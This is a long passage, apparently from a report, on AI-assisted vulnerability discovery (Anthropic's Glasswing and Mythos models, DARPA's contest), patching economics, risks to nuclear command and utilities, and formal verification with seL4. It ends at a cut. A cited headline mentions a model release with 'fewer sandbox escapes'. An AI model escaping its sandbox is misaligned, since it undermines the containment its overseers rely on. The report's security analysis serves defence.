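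There may be easier ways to mislead a leader than hacking. In December 2016 an obscure website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The incident ended with some embarrassment, but it happened when the two countries were not about to fight. AI can now forge recordings of a leader's voice, and a small group could release one during a real crisis.

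In January 2018, an employee in Hawaii mistakenly sent the public an alert about an incoming missile, and the authorities took 38 minutes to correct it. The alert terrified people, but the military soon confirmed that there was no missile, so it is evidently much easier to frighten the public than to deceive the people who watch the sensors.

### How worried are the experts?

Some analysts think hackers are most likely to contribute to a nuclear war by causing confusion. In a 2009 paper for an international commission on disarmament, Jason Fritz argued that terrorists might provoke a launch by faking warnings or degrading communications, which could be easier than building or stealing a bomb. Richard Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, was more concerned about governments. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he urged the US to talk to Russia and China about how digital technology adds uncertainty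 to nuclear command and attack warning.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has described how this uncertainty could be dangerous even if nobody wants a nuclear war. Some satellites and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. In a conventional war, one side might break into such a system to spy on conventional troops, and the other might conclude that its enemy was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton was thinking of states, but a small group that broke into the same system could cause the same misunderstanding, especially if the victim assumed that only a state could have done it.

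Others put more weight on isolation and human checks. In 2013 General Robert Kehler, then commander of US nuclear forces, told the Senate that the command system's age was in some ways an advantage. Much of it used dedicated wires between fixed points, which are very hard for an outsider to reach. When a senator asked whether Russia and China could stop hackers from launching their missiles, Kehler said he did not know.

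The two views are compatible if we treat the three dangers separately. Isolation, coded locks and the two-person rule make it extremely unlikely that a small group could launch a US missile. They do much less to stop a group from adding confusion to a crisis that states have already created. The group would need luck and good timing, and leaders would still have to make a terrible decision. But adding confusion takes far less technical skill than an unauthorised launch, and AI helps with the forgeries as well as the hacking.

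### Modernised nuclear command

US nuclear systems are losing some of their isolation as the military replaces old equipment. Until 2019 the US used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that sends messages to its nuclear forces. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that modernising nuclear command, communications and early-warning systems would cost $79 billion over ten years. New equipment can carry more data and is easier to repair, but it contains far more software and usually has more connections.

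The loose card in Wyoming showed that isolation alone did not make the old equipment safe. Parts wear out, and eventually nobody makes replacements. Modernisation should make accidental breakdowns less common, but it may give attackers more ways in. Which effect is larger depends on details that governments keep secret.

AI may also affect what leaders see. US commanders want it to help sort warning data faster, and in November 2024 the US and China both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule is sensible, but it would not prevent a false warning from misleading those humans. Petrov knew his warning system was crude and unreliable, so he had reason to doubt it. A president may have only minutes to decide, and a confidently worded AI summary could make it less likely that anyone checks the sensors behind it.

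The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* examines the official methods for measuring how reliably US nuclear command would work. It argues that these methods may overstate reliability in wartime, which could make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons. It also points out that the methods do not cover the reliability of AI algorithms or operations during a cyberattack, and that the military has said little about what will replace them.

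Official reviews give the public little information. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025) examined whether commanders could keep control after a nuclear attack, but it is entirely classified, with no redacted version. The secrecy makes sense because a list of weaknesses would help an attacker. But it leaves the public with a reassurance from Kehler about the old system that is more than a decade old, and no comparable evidence about the new one.

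## Will AI auditing fix the flaws before attackers use them?

AI models that can break into a well-defended network can also help its owner find the weaknesses first. If defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, better AI could make infrastructure safer. But attackers can still use a flaw that defenders have found and not yet repaired.

### Why defenders might win

A software company has several advantages over someone attacking its software. It has the source code its programmers wrote, whereas an attacker often has only the finished product. It can audit a program before any customer depends on it. AI developers can also give defenders a new model months before anyone else gets it. And when the company fixes a flaw, the fix protects everyone who installs the update, while an attacker has to break into each victim's system separately.

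These advantages should add up over time. A program that stops changing has a finite number of flaws, so each repair leaves fewer to find, as long as the repair doesn't add a new one. Attackers will get better models too, but defenders will already have removed most of the flaws such models can find.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts a risky period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, followed by a time when important software is much more secure and hacking is far less common. The British agencies AISI and NCSC are more cautious. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces their joint advice on how organisations can keep a "defender advantage" if they prepare now. Unlike the two agencies, Anthropic sells models that audit software.

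Having the source code gives defenders less of an advantage over attackers than one might expect. Much of the world's infrastructure depends on open-source software, which attackers can read too. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos Preview model could develop exploits for programs without access to their source code.

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* objects that attackers need only one good flaw, while defenders have to find them all. Galois, which works on formal verification, recommends proving software correct instead. The objection is slightly overstated, because an attack on infrastructure usually takes several steps, and defenders only have to find the flaws that attackers would find.

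### How good is AI at finding flaws?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether software could find and repair flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched about 54 million lines of open-source code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They patched 43 of those 54 and also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

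Progress since then has been rapid. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, reported counts of AI-discovered flaws stayed in the single or double digits through most of 2025. Then Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found more than 500.

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. By late May, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that about 30% of the findings at the security company Palo Alto Networks were false alarms, although the rate fell once the company had taught the models about its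 products.

The best public example of AI auditing is Mozilla's Firefox browser. 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* reports that Mozilla made 25 security fixes in January 2026 and 423 in April. Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in one version of the browser. But Mozilla was already making about 65 fixes a month in February and March with Opus 4.6 and a new system for directing the model's search. 80,000 Hours therefore credits both the search system and the newer model for the increase.

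*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tried to separate these effects more generally. It combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to use flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI was less sure about the ability to find flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations together published 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, and in May 262% more. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the models, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running them. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the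 flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

The rise continued after the review. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counts around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

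If spending explains most of the increase, the defenders' head start is smaller than it looks, because an attacker with an older model and enough money could have found many of the same flaws. The jump in exploit writing helps both sides, since a working exploit saves defenders hours of checking whether a flaw is real but can also be used in an attack.

The program curl, which transfers data between computers, is a harder test because people had already audited it heavily. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview worked better than earlier tools. Mythos Preview may not be much better at finding flaws, or curl may have few serious flaws left, as we would expect after years of careful auditing if the optimistic argument is right.

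### Finding is faster than fixing

Besides helping its partners, Anthropic used its models to scan open-source projects and published running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May figures for reports and patches, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the November figures.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
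|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws that developers had patched | 97 | 629 |

Developers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Many of the reports were recent, so these figures understate how many they will eventually fix. But Anthropic had not yet reported most of its findings, because people must first check that each one is real.

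In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but was suspicious of the early results. He found it odd that developers had patched almost none of the flaws, and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check the results.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". Cornelißen thinks this is partly a misreading. VulnCheck counted the flaws that Anthropic's public register marks as fixed, but Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 for which developers have released a patch. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its tone.

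VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic. This is a weak criticism, because the number would be low if the programme worked and defenders fixed the flaws before anyone attacked. It would also be low if attackers would never have bothered with most of these flaws, and we can't tell from the count alone which explanation is right.

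The complaint about volunteers is more convincing. Unpaid or poorly resourced developers, known as maintainers, look after much of the open-source software that companies rely on. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to write patches. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects its findings without human review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for every finding.

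Stenberg received 45 reports about curl. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor, which left nine to assess. A maintainer with less time or experience might not have been able to review them.

Organisations that repair their own code do much better. Businesses patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Anthropic's scanning tool in the three weeks after its launch. Mozilla also repairs its own code, with paid staff who know Firefox well. Cornelißen's much smaller project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, which have fixed 80% of them. He attributes the high fix rate to checking every finding and sending evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. He is describing his own service, but his explanation fits the curl case.

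### Why installation matters most

Even if a developer writes a patch the day a flaw is found, a water company that never installs the patch remains vulnerable. A simple model shows how much installing patches matters.

Suppose that thousands of sites run the same system, which has 100 flaws. An attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.05, and defenders find and fix each one with probability 0.95. A share *u* of the sites installs the fixes. At a site that installs nothing, the attacker has an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5 usable flaws. At a site that installs everything, only 5% of the flaws remain, so the attacker has 5 × 0.05 = 0.25. Averaging over all the sites gives:

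Usable flaws at an average site = 100 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95*u*)

| Share of sites that install the fixes | Usable flaws at an average site |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 30% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 |
| 95% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

If 30% of sites install the fixes, finding all 100 flaws instead of 95 would lower the average only from 3.6 to 3.5. If defenders still found 95 but persuaded 95% of sites to install the fixes, the average would fall to 0.5. So once auditing is reasonably good, money spent on helping owners install updates does more than money spent on a better model.

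The flaws are also spread unevenly across sites. At 30% installation, the average is 3.6 usable flaws per site, but the 70% of sites that don't install the fixes have about five each, and an attacker who can choose targets will choose those. Because the software is the same everywhere, an exploit that works at one of these sites works at all of them. Even at sites that install every fix, the attacker has about a 22% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defenders missed.

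In the model, attackers and defenders find flaws independently, so a flaw that defenders miss is no easier or harder for an attacker to find than any other. This assumption is probably wrong, because if both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. A site that installs the fixes will then be safer than the model predicts. In the extreme case, defenders find every flaw the attacker would have found, so an up-to-date site has no usable flaws, while a site that installs no fixes still has five.

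There is some evidence of this overlap. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's register rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, and suggests that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that, as models improve, different people increasingly find the same vulnerabilities. But if an attacker used a very different method that happened to find exactly the five flaws that defenders missed, every site would be vulnerable, however diligently it installed updates.

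### Patches as clues for attackers

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old version of the program with the new one. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, argues that AI makes published descriptions of flaws more useful to attackers, which makes delays in patching more dangerous. Koch cites an older experiment in which an AI agent exploited a substantial share of a small set of real vulnerabilities after reading their published descriptions.

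Suppose attackers can exploit half of the 95 flaws that defenders have fixed and published. A site that hasn't installed the fixes then has about 48 usable flaws instead of five. With these numbers, auditing lowers the average number of usable flaws per site if more than 90% of sites install the fixes, and raises it if fewer do.

The calculation is a reason to publish and install fixes carefully, particularly where owners are slow to patch, rather than to stop auditing. A site with five usable flaws is already easy to break into, so going from five to 48 makes less difference than it seems. Attackers' chance of finding each flaw will also rise above 5% as their models improve, and if defenders did nothing, every site would become more vulnerable with no patch to install.

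Anthropic has had to balance these risks in its own disclosure rules. From January 2027, it will normally give suppliers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before making it public, because someone else may find it in the meantime. It will also wait 30 days instead of 45 after a patch is available before sharing the full technical details. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, *Infosecurity* magazine reported in October. Many owners will therefore still be exposed when the details appear.

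Anthropic makes an exception for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure, and will agree on a timetable with the supplier. This is sensible, but other people who find the same flaw may not wait.

### New software and old controllers

The argument that a program has finitely many flaws works only if the program stops changing. Mozilla releases a new version of Firefox about every four weeks, and each may contain new flaws. AI also helps programmers write more code, so the number of flaws could rise even if AI makes no more mistakes per line than people do.

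*Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. Suppliers had released fixes for the five that the firm had made public, but many of the others still had no fix. This software may or may not have been written with AI, so its flaws are only indirect evidence about AI-written code.

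Developers can respond by auditing every change before release, which takes less work than searching the whole program again. Flaws that the audit misses can still accumulate. If each monthly release adds 20 flaws and the audit catches 95% of them, one gets through each month, or 12 in a year. Software becomes safer only if later audits remove old flaws faster than new ones get through.

Industrial controllers, by contrast, may run the same software for a decade, so in principle defenders could find nearly all its flaws. But owners often can't install the fixes, and an audit can't repair a protocol that never checks who sent a command.

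Anthropic acknowledged in its October announcement that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*). It still expects its models to help find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them to cut off power or make water unsafe.

Auditing can still help indirectly. An attacker usually has to pass through office computers, remote-access equipment or a gateway before reaching an old controller, and owners can update most of these more easily than the controller itself. AI could also look for default passwords and unnecessary internet connections, which enabled many of the attacks in Poland and the US. Finding these doesn't require a very advanced model, but someone still has to fix them.

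### How long does the head start last?

Defenders got Mythos Preview in April 2026. By November anyone could download a comparable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the head start was roughly seven months. It typically takes three months to patch an exploited vulnerability, so a well-run company could have found and fixed many flaws in that time. But a utility that can take its controls offline only once a year might not have had a chance to install the fixes.

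Closed models keep improving, so defenders will get a new head start with each generation. When an open-weight model catches up, it should mostly find flaws that defenders have already had several months to fix. But this helps only defenders with access to the best models and the staff to use them. Glasswing initially included only about 50 organisations.

Anthropic has since widened access. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers can use Mythos 5 to scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model other instructions, which makes the model harder to misuse. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October it merged its programmes for defenders into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic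 Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Restricting access to the models slows attackers, but it also delays access for many defenders. This is a particular problem for small utilities, which are the least likely to apply for a special programme and may need the most help once they have access.

### Help for utilities in autumn 2026

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that the company will provide 11 founding partners with models, engineers and research on attackers. The partners include Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers. They will look for and fix vulnerabilities in their customers' systems.

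Working through these companies makes sense because a small waterworks may already buy equipment or services from one of them, and a controller manufacturer can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. But Sabin notes it is unclear how the partners will test and install fixes without interrupting a utility's service. Anthropic also did not say who would pay for the computing. It has offered models and technical support to more than half of US states, according to Johnson. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a separate offer of credits to state, local and tribal governments, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government.

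Credits won't help much if nobody has time to read the results. On 20 October the consulting company Accenture, Dragos and the security training provider SANS Institute (2026) announced a foundation that addresses this more directly. It will give small American water, electricity and gas utilities free monitoring software, hardware, training and help with installation.

The three organisations have committed about $10 million in money and services for up to 500 utilities, or roughly $20,000 each. They estimate that more than 50,000 utilities have annual revenue below the $100 million limit and may need support, so the first phase will reach at most 1% of them. Covering all 50,000 at the same cost per utility would take about $1 billion, and the monitoring would still need staff after the initial help ended.

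The foundation also does a different job from Glasswing. Dragos's software shows a utility what equipment it has, which vulnerabilities that equipment contains and whether someone may be attacking it, but doesn't fix the faulty software. For a site that can't patch its controllers, Dragos's software may be more useful than another list of flaws, if someone responds to its warnings.

It is too early to judge either programme. Anthropic said in October that several partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but the announcement gave no figures for utilities. The company said it would first learn from a small group of providers which methods work. Anthropic also reports that, in an earlier experiment, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant in far less time than a human expert would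 have needed. Defenders could use such exercises to find weaknesses more often, but the experiment did not test whether a real plant could fix them.

The US government might normally help connect AI companies with thousands of small utilities. But Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reports that the government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would lead this work. Private programmes can partly fill the gap, but a utility with no security staff may not know they exist.

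## What does formal verification prove, and has it stopped attackers?

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of flaws in advance, however good the attacker's AI model is, whereas an audit can't show that it has found every flaw. The guarantee covers only the software and properties in the proof, so attackers will look for weaknesses outside it. In a few demanding tests, professional attackers have failed to break into vehicles built on verified software. There is much less public evidence about real attacks.

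### How a proof differs from a test

Testers run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Even for the water tank's controller, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If the sensor reports whole percentages from 0 to 100, there are about 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten readings. At a million sequences a second, trying them all would take about 3.5 million years. Good testers choose the cases they think are most likely to fail, but an attacker needs only one failure they missed.

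A proof covers all the sequences at once. Producing one takes four steps:

1. **Specification.** Engineers write down precisely what the program must and must not do.
2. **Model.** They translate the program into mathematics, with rules for what each instruction does and what the outside world may do.
3. **Proof.** They show that every possible run of the model meets the specification.
4. **Check.** A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

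A mistake in the third step does little harm, because the checker will reject the proof. Mistakes in the first two steps are more dangerous, because the checker has no information about what the engineers wanted or how the real equipment behaves.

### A proof about the water tank

Suppose the tank's controller should start the pump below 40% and stop it above 80%. To avoid sending the same command over and over, it sends the "off" command only when the level crosses 80%:

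```
At the start: the pump is off, and previous = the current reading

Each cycle:
    reading = level reported by the sensor
    if reading > 80 and previous <= 80: switch the pump off
    if reading < 40: switch the pump on
    previous = reading
```

The specification is that the pump never runs when the level is above the limit. More exactly, if the reading is above 80 at the end of a cycle, the pump is off.

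The proof uses induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that each cycle preserves it. At the start the pump is off, so the property holds. Now suppose it held at the end of the last cycle. There are four possibilities for the new reading:

- **It is above 80 and the previous one was not.** The program switches the pump off.
- **Both readings are above 80.** The program does nothing. The pump was already off at the end of the last cycle, so it stays off.
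- **It is below 40.** The program switches the pump on, but the reading is not above 80.
- **It is between 40 and 80.** The reading is not above 80, so the pump may be on or off.

The property therefore survives every cycle, and it holds however long the program runs.

Attempting a proof can also reveal a bug. Suppose the limit is 90%, the pump is running and the reading is 85% when an operator lowers the limit to 80%. The next reading is 86%. Both readings are above the new limit, so the program detects no crossing and leaves the pump running. Testers would notice this only if they lowered the limit below the current reading while the pump was running. Someone attempting the proof would get stuck on the second case, because the pump was not off at the end of the last cycle.

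Suppose the limit stays at 80%, but an attacker makes the sensor report 60% while the pump is running. Every cycle then falls under the fourth case, so the pump keeps running and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid because it covers the sensor reading, not the actual water level. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

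Engineers can prove a limit on the water level if they assume that the sensor is never wrong by more than two percentage points and that the level never rises by more than one point between readings. If the pump is still on after a reading, the reading was at most 80%, so the true level was at most 82% and can reach at most 83% before the next reading. The tank is safe as long as both assumptions hold, but the attacker's false reading breaks the first one.

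The model also assumes that only this program switches the pump. If the pump also accepts network commands, an intruder could switch it without altering the program.

### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has unlimited access to the hardware, so one flaw in it can undermine every other program on the computer. A microkernel leaves as much as possible to ordinary programs, including the handling of files and networks. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*).

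Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, presented what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the most abstract level, for example, the kernel may choose any ready program to run next. At a more detailed level, it searches for one by priority. The third level is the C code itself.

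The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step allowed by the detailed description, and that every step in the detailed description matches one in the abstract description. It places no restrictions on the programs running on top of the kernel, which could be faulty or malicious. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request from these programs can crash the kernel or trap it in an endless loop.

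Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One new feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which controls the processor more directly. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, says it covered 7,500 of the C lines. The proof left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and it assumed that the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns C into machine code, were correct. It ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, nine of which went into general tools and methods.

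Before the team verified the C code, people using the kernel had found 16 defects in it. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of verification, because the earlier users were mainly students working on projects and a team adapting the kernel to another processor, not professional testers.

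Klein and colleagues acknowledged that such a proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification, but pointed out that the specification was a third as long and easier to reason about. Researchers have since proved security properties of the specification, including integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn information without permission). For some processors, they have also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler.

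Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026, with support from Britain's NCSC. In June it verified a RISC-V version of seL4 that can limit how much processor time each program uses. The proofs still apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, although most modern chips have several. Work on a multicore version is in progress.

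The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. The project has an interest in saying so, but its code and proofs are public, and anyone who found such a defect would gain recognition among kernel researchers.

### Containing software that nobody has verified

Hardly anyone could afford to verify all the software in a power plant to this standard, but a verified kernel helps because it can keep programs apart. Under seL4, a program can reach a piece of memory, a device or another program only if it holds a capability, a kind of unforgeable key that the kernel checks every time. A whole copy of Linux can run inside one compartment, with no keys to anything outside it.

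In the water tank's controller, the pump logic could run in one compartment and the software that sends reports to the office in another. An intruder who took over the reporting software could send false reports, but couldn't change the pump logic or its limits. The engineers would need to verify the kernel, the pump logic and the connection between the compartments, but not the much larger reporting software.

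This kind of isolation addresses the weakness behind the Jeep Cherokee takeover. If the internet-connected component has no route to the brakes, an attacker who takes it over can do much less.

The intruder might also try to keep the processor so busy that the pump logic never runs. The version of seL4 that Proofcraft verified in June is meant to prevent this. Heiser gives the example of a network program limited to two microseconds in every ten, which leaves 80% of the processor's time for everything else.

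Using a microkernel does not by itself make a system secure. Heiser notes that three commercial microkernel systems without formal proofs have had critical vulnerabilities. He is one of seL4's creators, so he is not a neutral judge of its competitors, but a single flaw in any kernel can open all the compartments at once.

### DARPA's test with a drone and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) comes closest to testing whether verification stops attackers. It set out to protect several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes what happened when a Red Team of professional attackers tried to break in.

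| Stage | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | Six weeks, all documents and source code | Serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks, all documents and source code | No successful break-in |
| Quadcopter and Little Bird with seL4 | The same, plus full control of a Linux compartment on board | No remote break-in and no escape from the compartment |
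| Final demonstration | Malware loaded by a maintenance worker or hidden in a camera | Little Bird stayed inside its permitted area |

At first, the Red Team could take over the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer. The researchers then spent 16 months replacing much of its software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They proved that the new code was free of memory errors, a common source of exploits, and that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or sent without the right credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message it received.

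In the next stage, the researchers added seL4 and deliberately put unverified software on board, including a Linux program that processed camera images. They gave the Red Team administrator rights in the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. The team attacked from there during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. On the Little Bird, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling between the old software and the new.

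Few attackers will have such favourable conditions. Heiser also describes a later public test at the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, where DARPA invited visitors to take over a drone protected by seL4 and nobody succeeded.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers also gave the quadcopter a new processor, a safer programming language and a check on who was sending commands. Those changes alone might have kept the Red Team out of the quadcopter. The proofs probably mattered most in the Linux test, because the attackers were already on board and a single mistake in the kernel could have let them out.

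The rules also barred the Red Team from touching the vehicles or attacking the hardware, which the programme assumed worked correctly. The guarantee didn't cover jamming, because a proof about the quadcopter's software can't ensure that radio messages arrive. The rebuilt quadcopter also initially lacked some of the original's functions, such as part of its satellite navigation, and a smaller program is usually easier to defend.

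Fisher, Launchbury and Richards helped run the programme, so they had reason to present it favourably. The Red Team's tests also took place years before AI agents could break into a network like Zero Energy. A more skilled attacker can't make a valid proof false, but may be better at finding a false assumption behind it.

There is little public information about attacks on verified systems in ordinary use. Heiser says that national security systems and electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO use seL4. Neither his article nor the seL4 project's account of its record describes a real attack that the kernel stopped. Such attacks may have failed unnoticed, or attackers may have preferred the far more numerous targets with default passwords.

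### Bugs at the edges of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. In a distributed system, several computers work together, for example by keeping copies of the same data in case one fails.

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
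|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Interface with the network, disk or operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a message arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The last row is impressive because protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found many protocol bugs in the records of mature, unverified systems. They might still have missed some, and three research prototypes are a small sample.

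Most of the bugs were at the interface. The server in the example crashed because its developers had assumed that the operating system would deliver each message whole. The proof was correct under that assumption, but real networks often split messages. Another interface bug let a user insert extra commands into a request, the kind of flaw an attacker looks for.

Other verified software shows a similar pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which researchers fed randomly generated programs to various C compilers and found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in a then-unverified part and in its description of the hardware. In the verified part, the researchers could not find the kind of bug that every other compiler had, even after about six years of processor time.

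Mistakes in specifications also occur outside research prototypes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* cites a 2024 paper that found ten such mistakes in real software libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon's cloud business.

seL4 has had such problems too. The project has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the code that starts it. seL4's release notes for version 16.0.0 (2026) describe two critical flaws that the developers fixed in July. One could crash even verified versions on some older Arm processors, because the proof assumed that certain operations on the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, were safe. The other could let an attacker take over the kernel, but only in a version for Intel-type processors that nobody had verified. A buyer who hears that a product "uses seL4" should therefore ask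 which version it uses and what the proof for that version covers.

### Attacks that leave the proof intact

An attacker can sometimes make correct software misbehave by disturbing the hardware. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same parts of memory so often that neighbouring bits change. If one of those bits controls which program may use a pump, the proof no longer applies to the running computer. Overheating, radiation or a badly designed chip can have similar effects.

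Secrets can also leak through timing. Two programs that share a processor slow each other down slightly, so one may be able to work out what the other is doing from how long its own work takes. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover these leaks. Researchers at the University of New South Wales were still working on a proof that would cover them, according to the programme of seL4's September 2026 summit. This is less urgent for a water company, because the tank level isn't very sensitive, but an attacker might be able to steal an encryption key this way and then send valid commands.

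Stolen passwords are a much more common problem. The rebuilt quadcopter rejected messages from anyone without the right credentials, but it would accept them from a thief who had those credentials. Similarly, a perfectly verified controller with a default password would accept commands from anyone who knew the password.

Verification could help more with controllers that don't check who sent a command. The manufacturer would first have to add such a check, which would provide most of the protection. A proof could then show that no programming mistake lets an attacker bypass it.

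Insiders are harder to stop because they have permission to do some of the damage. The last HACMS demonstration was encouraging, but it covered a maintenance worker who loaded malware onto a helicopter whose flight limits were protected by verified software. Someone authorised to change those limits could have changed them. Vitek Boden no longer had permission to send commands when he spilled sewage in Maroochy Shire. A system that checked credentials would have stopped him if the council had cancelled his, but not while he was still working there.

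Finally, a system built from verified parts can still fail. Anjana Rajan argued in her keynote at the seL4 summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". For example, two verified controllers might each keep their own tank below 80% but together draw so much water that a third district runs dry. Both would still meet their specifications, because neither specification covers that district's supply.

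### Checking the assumptions

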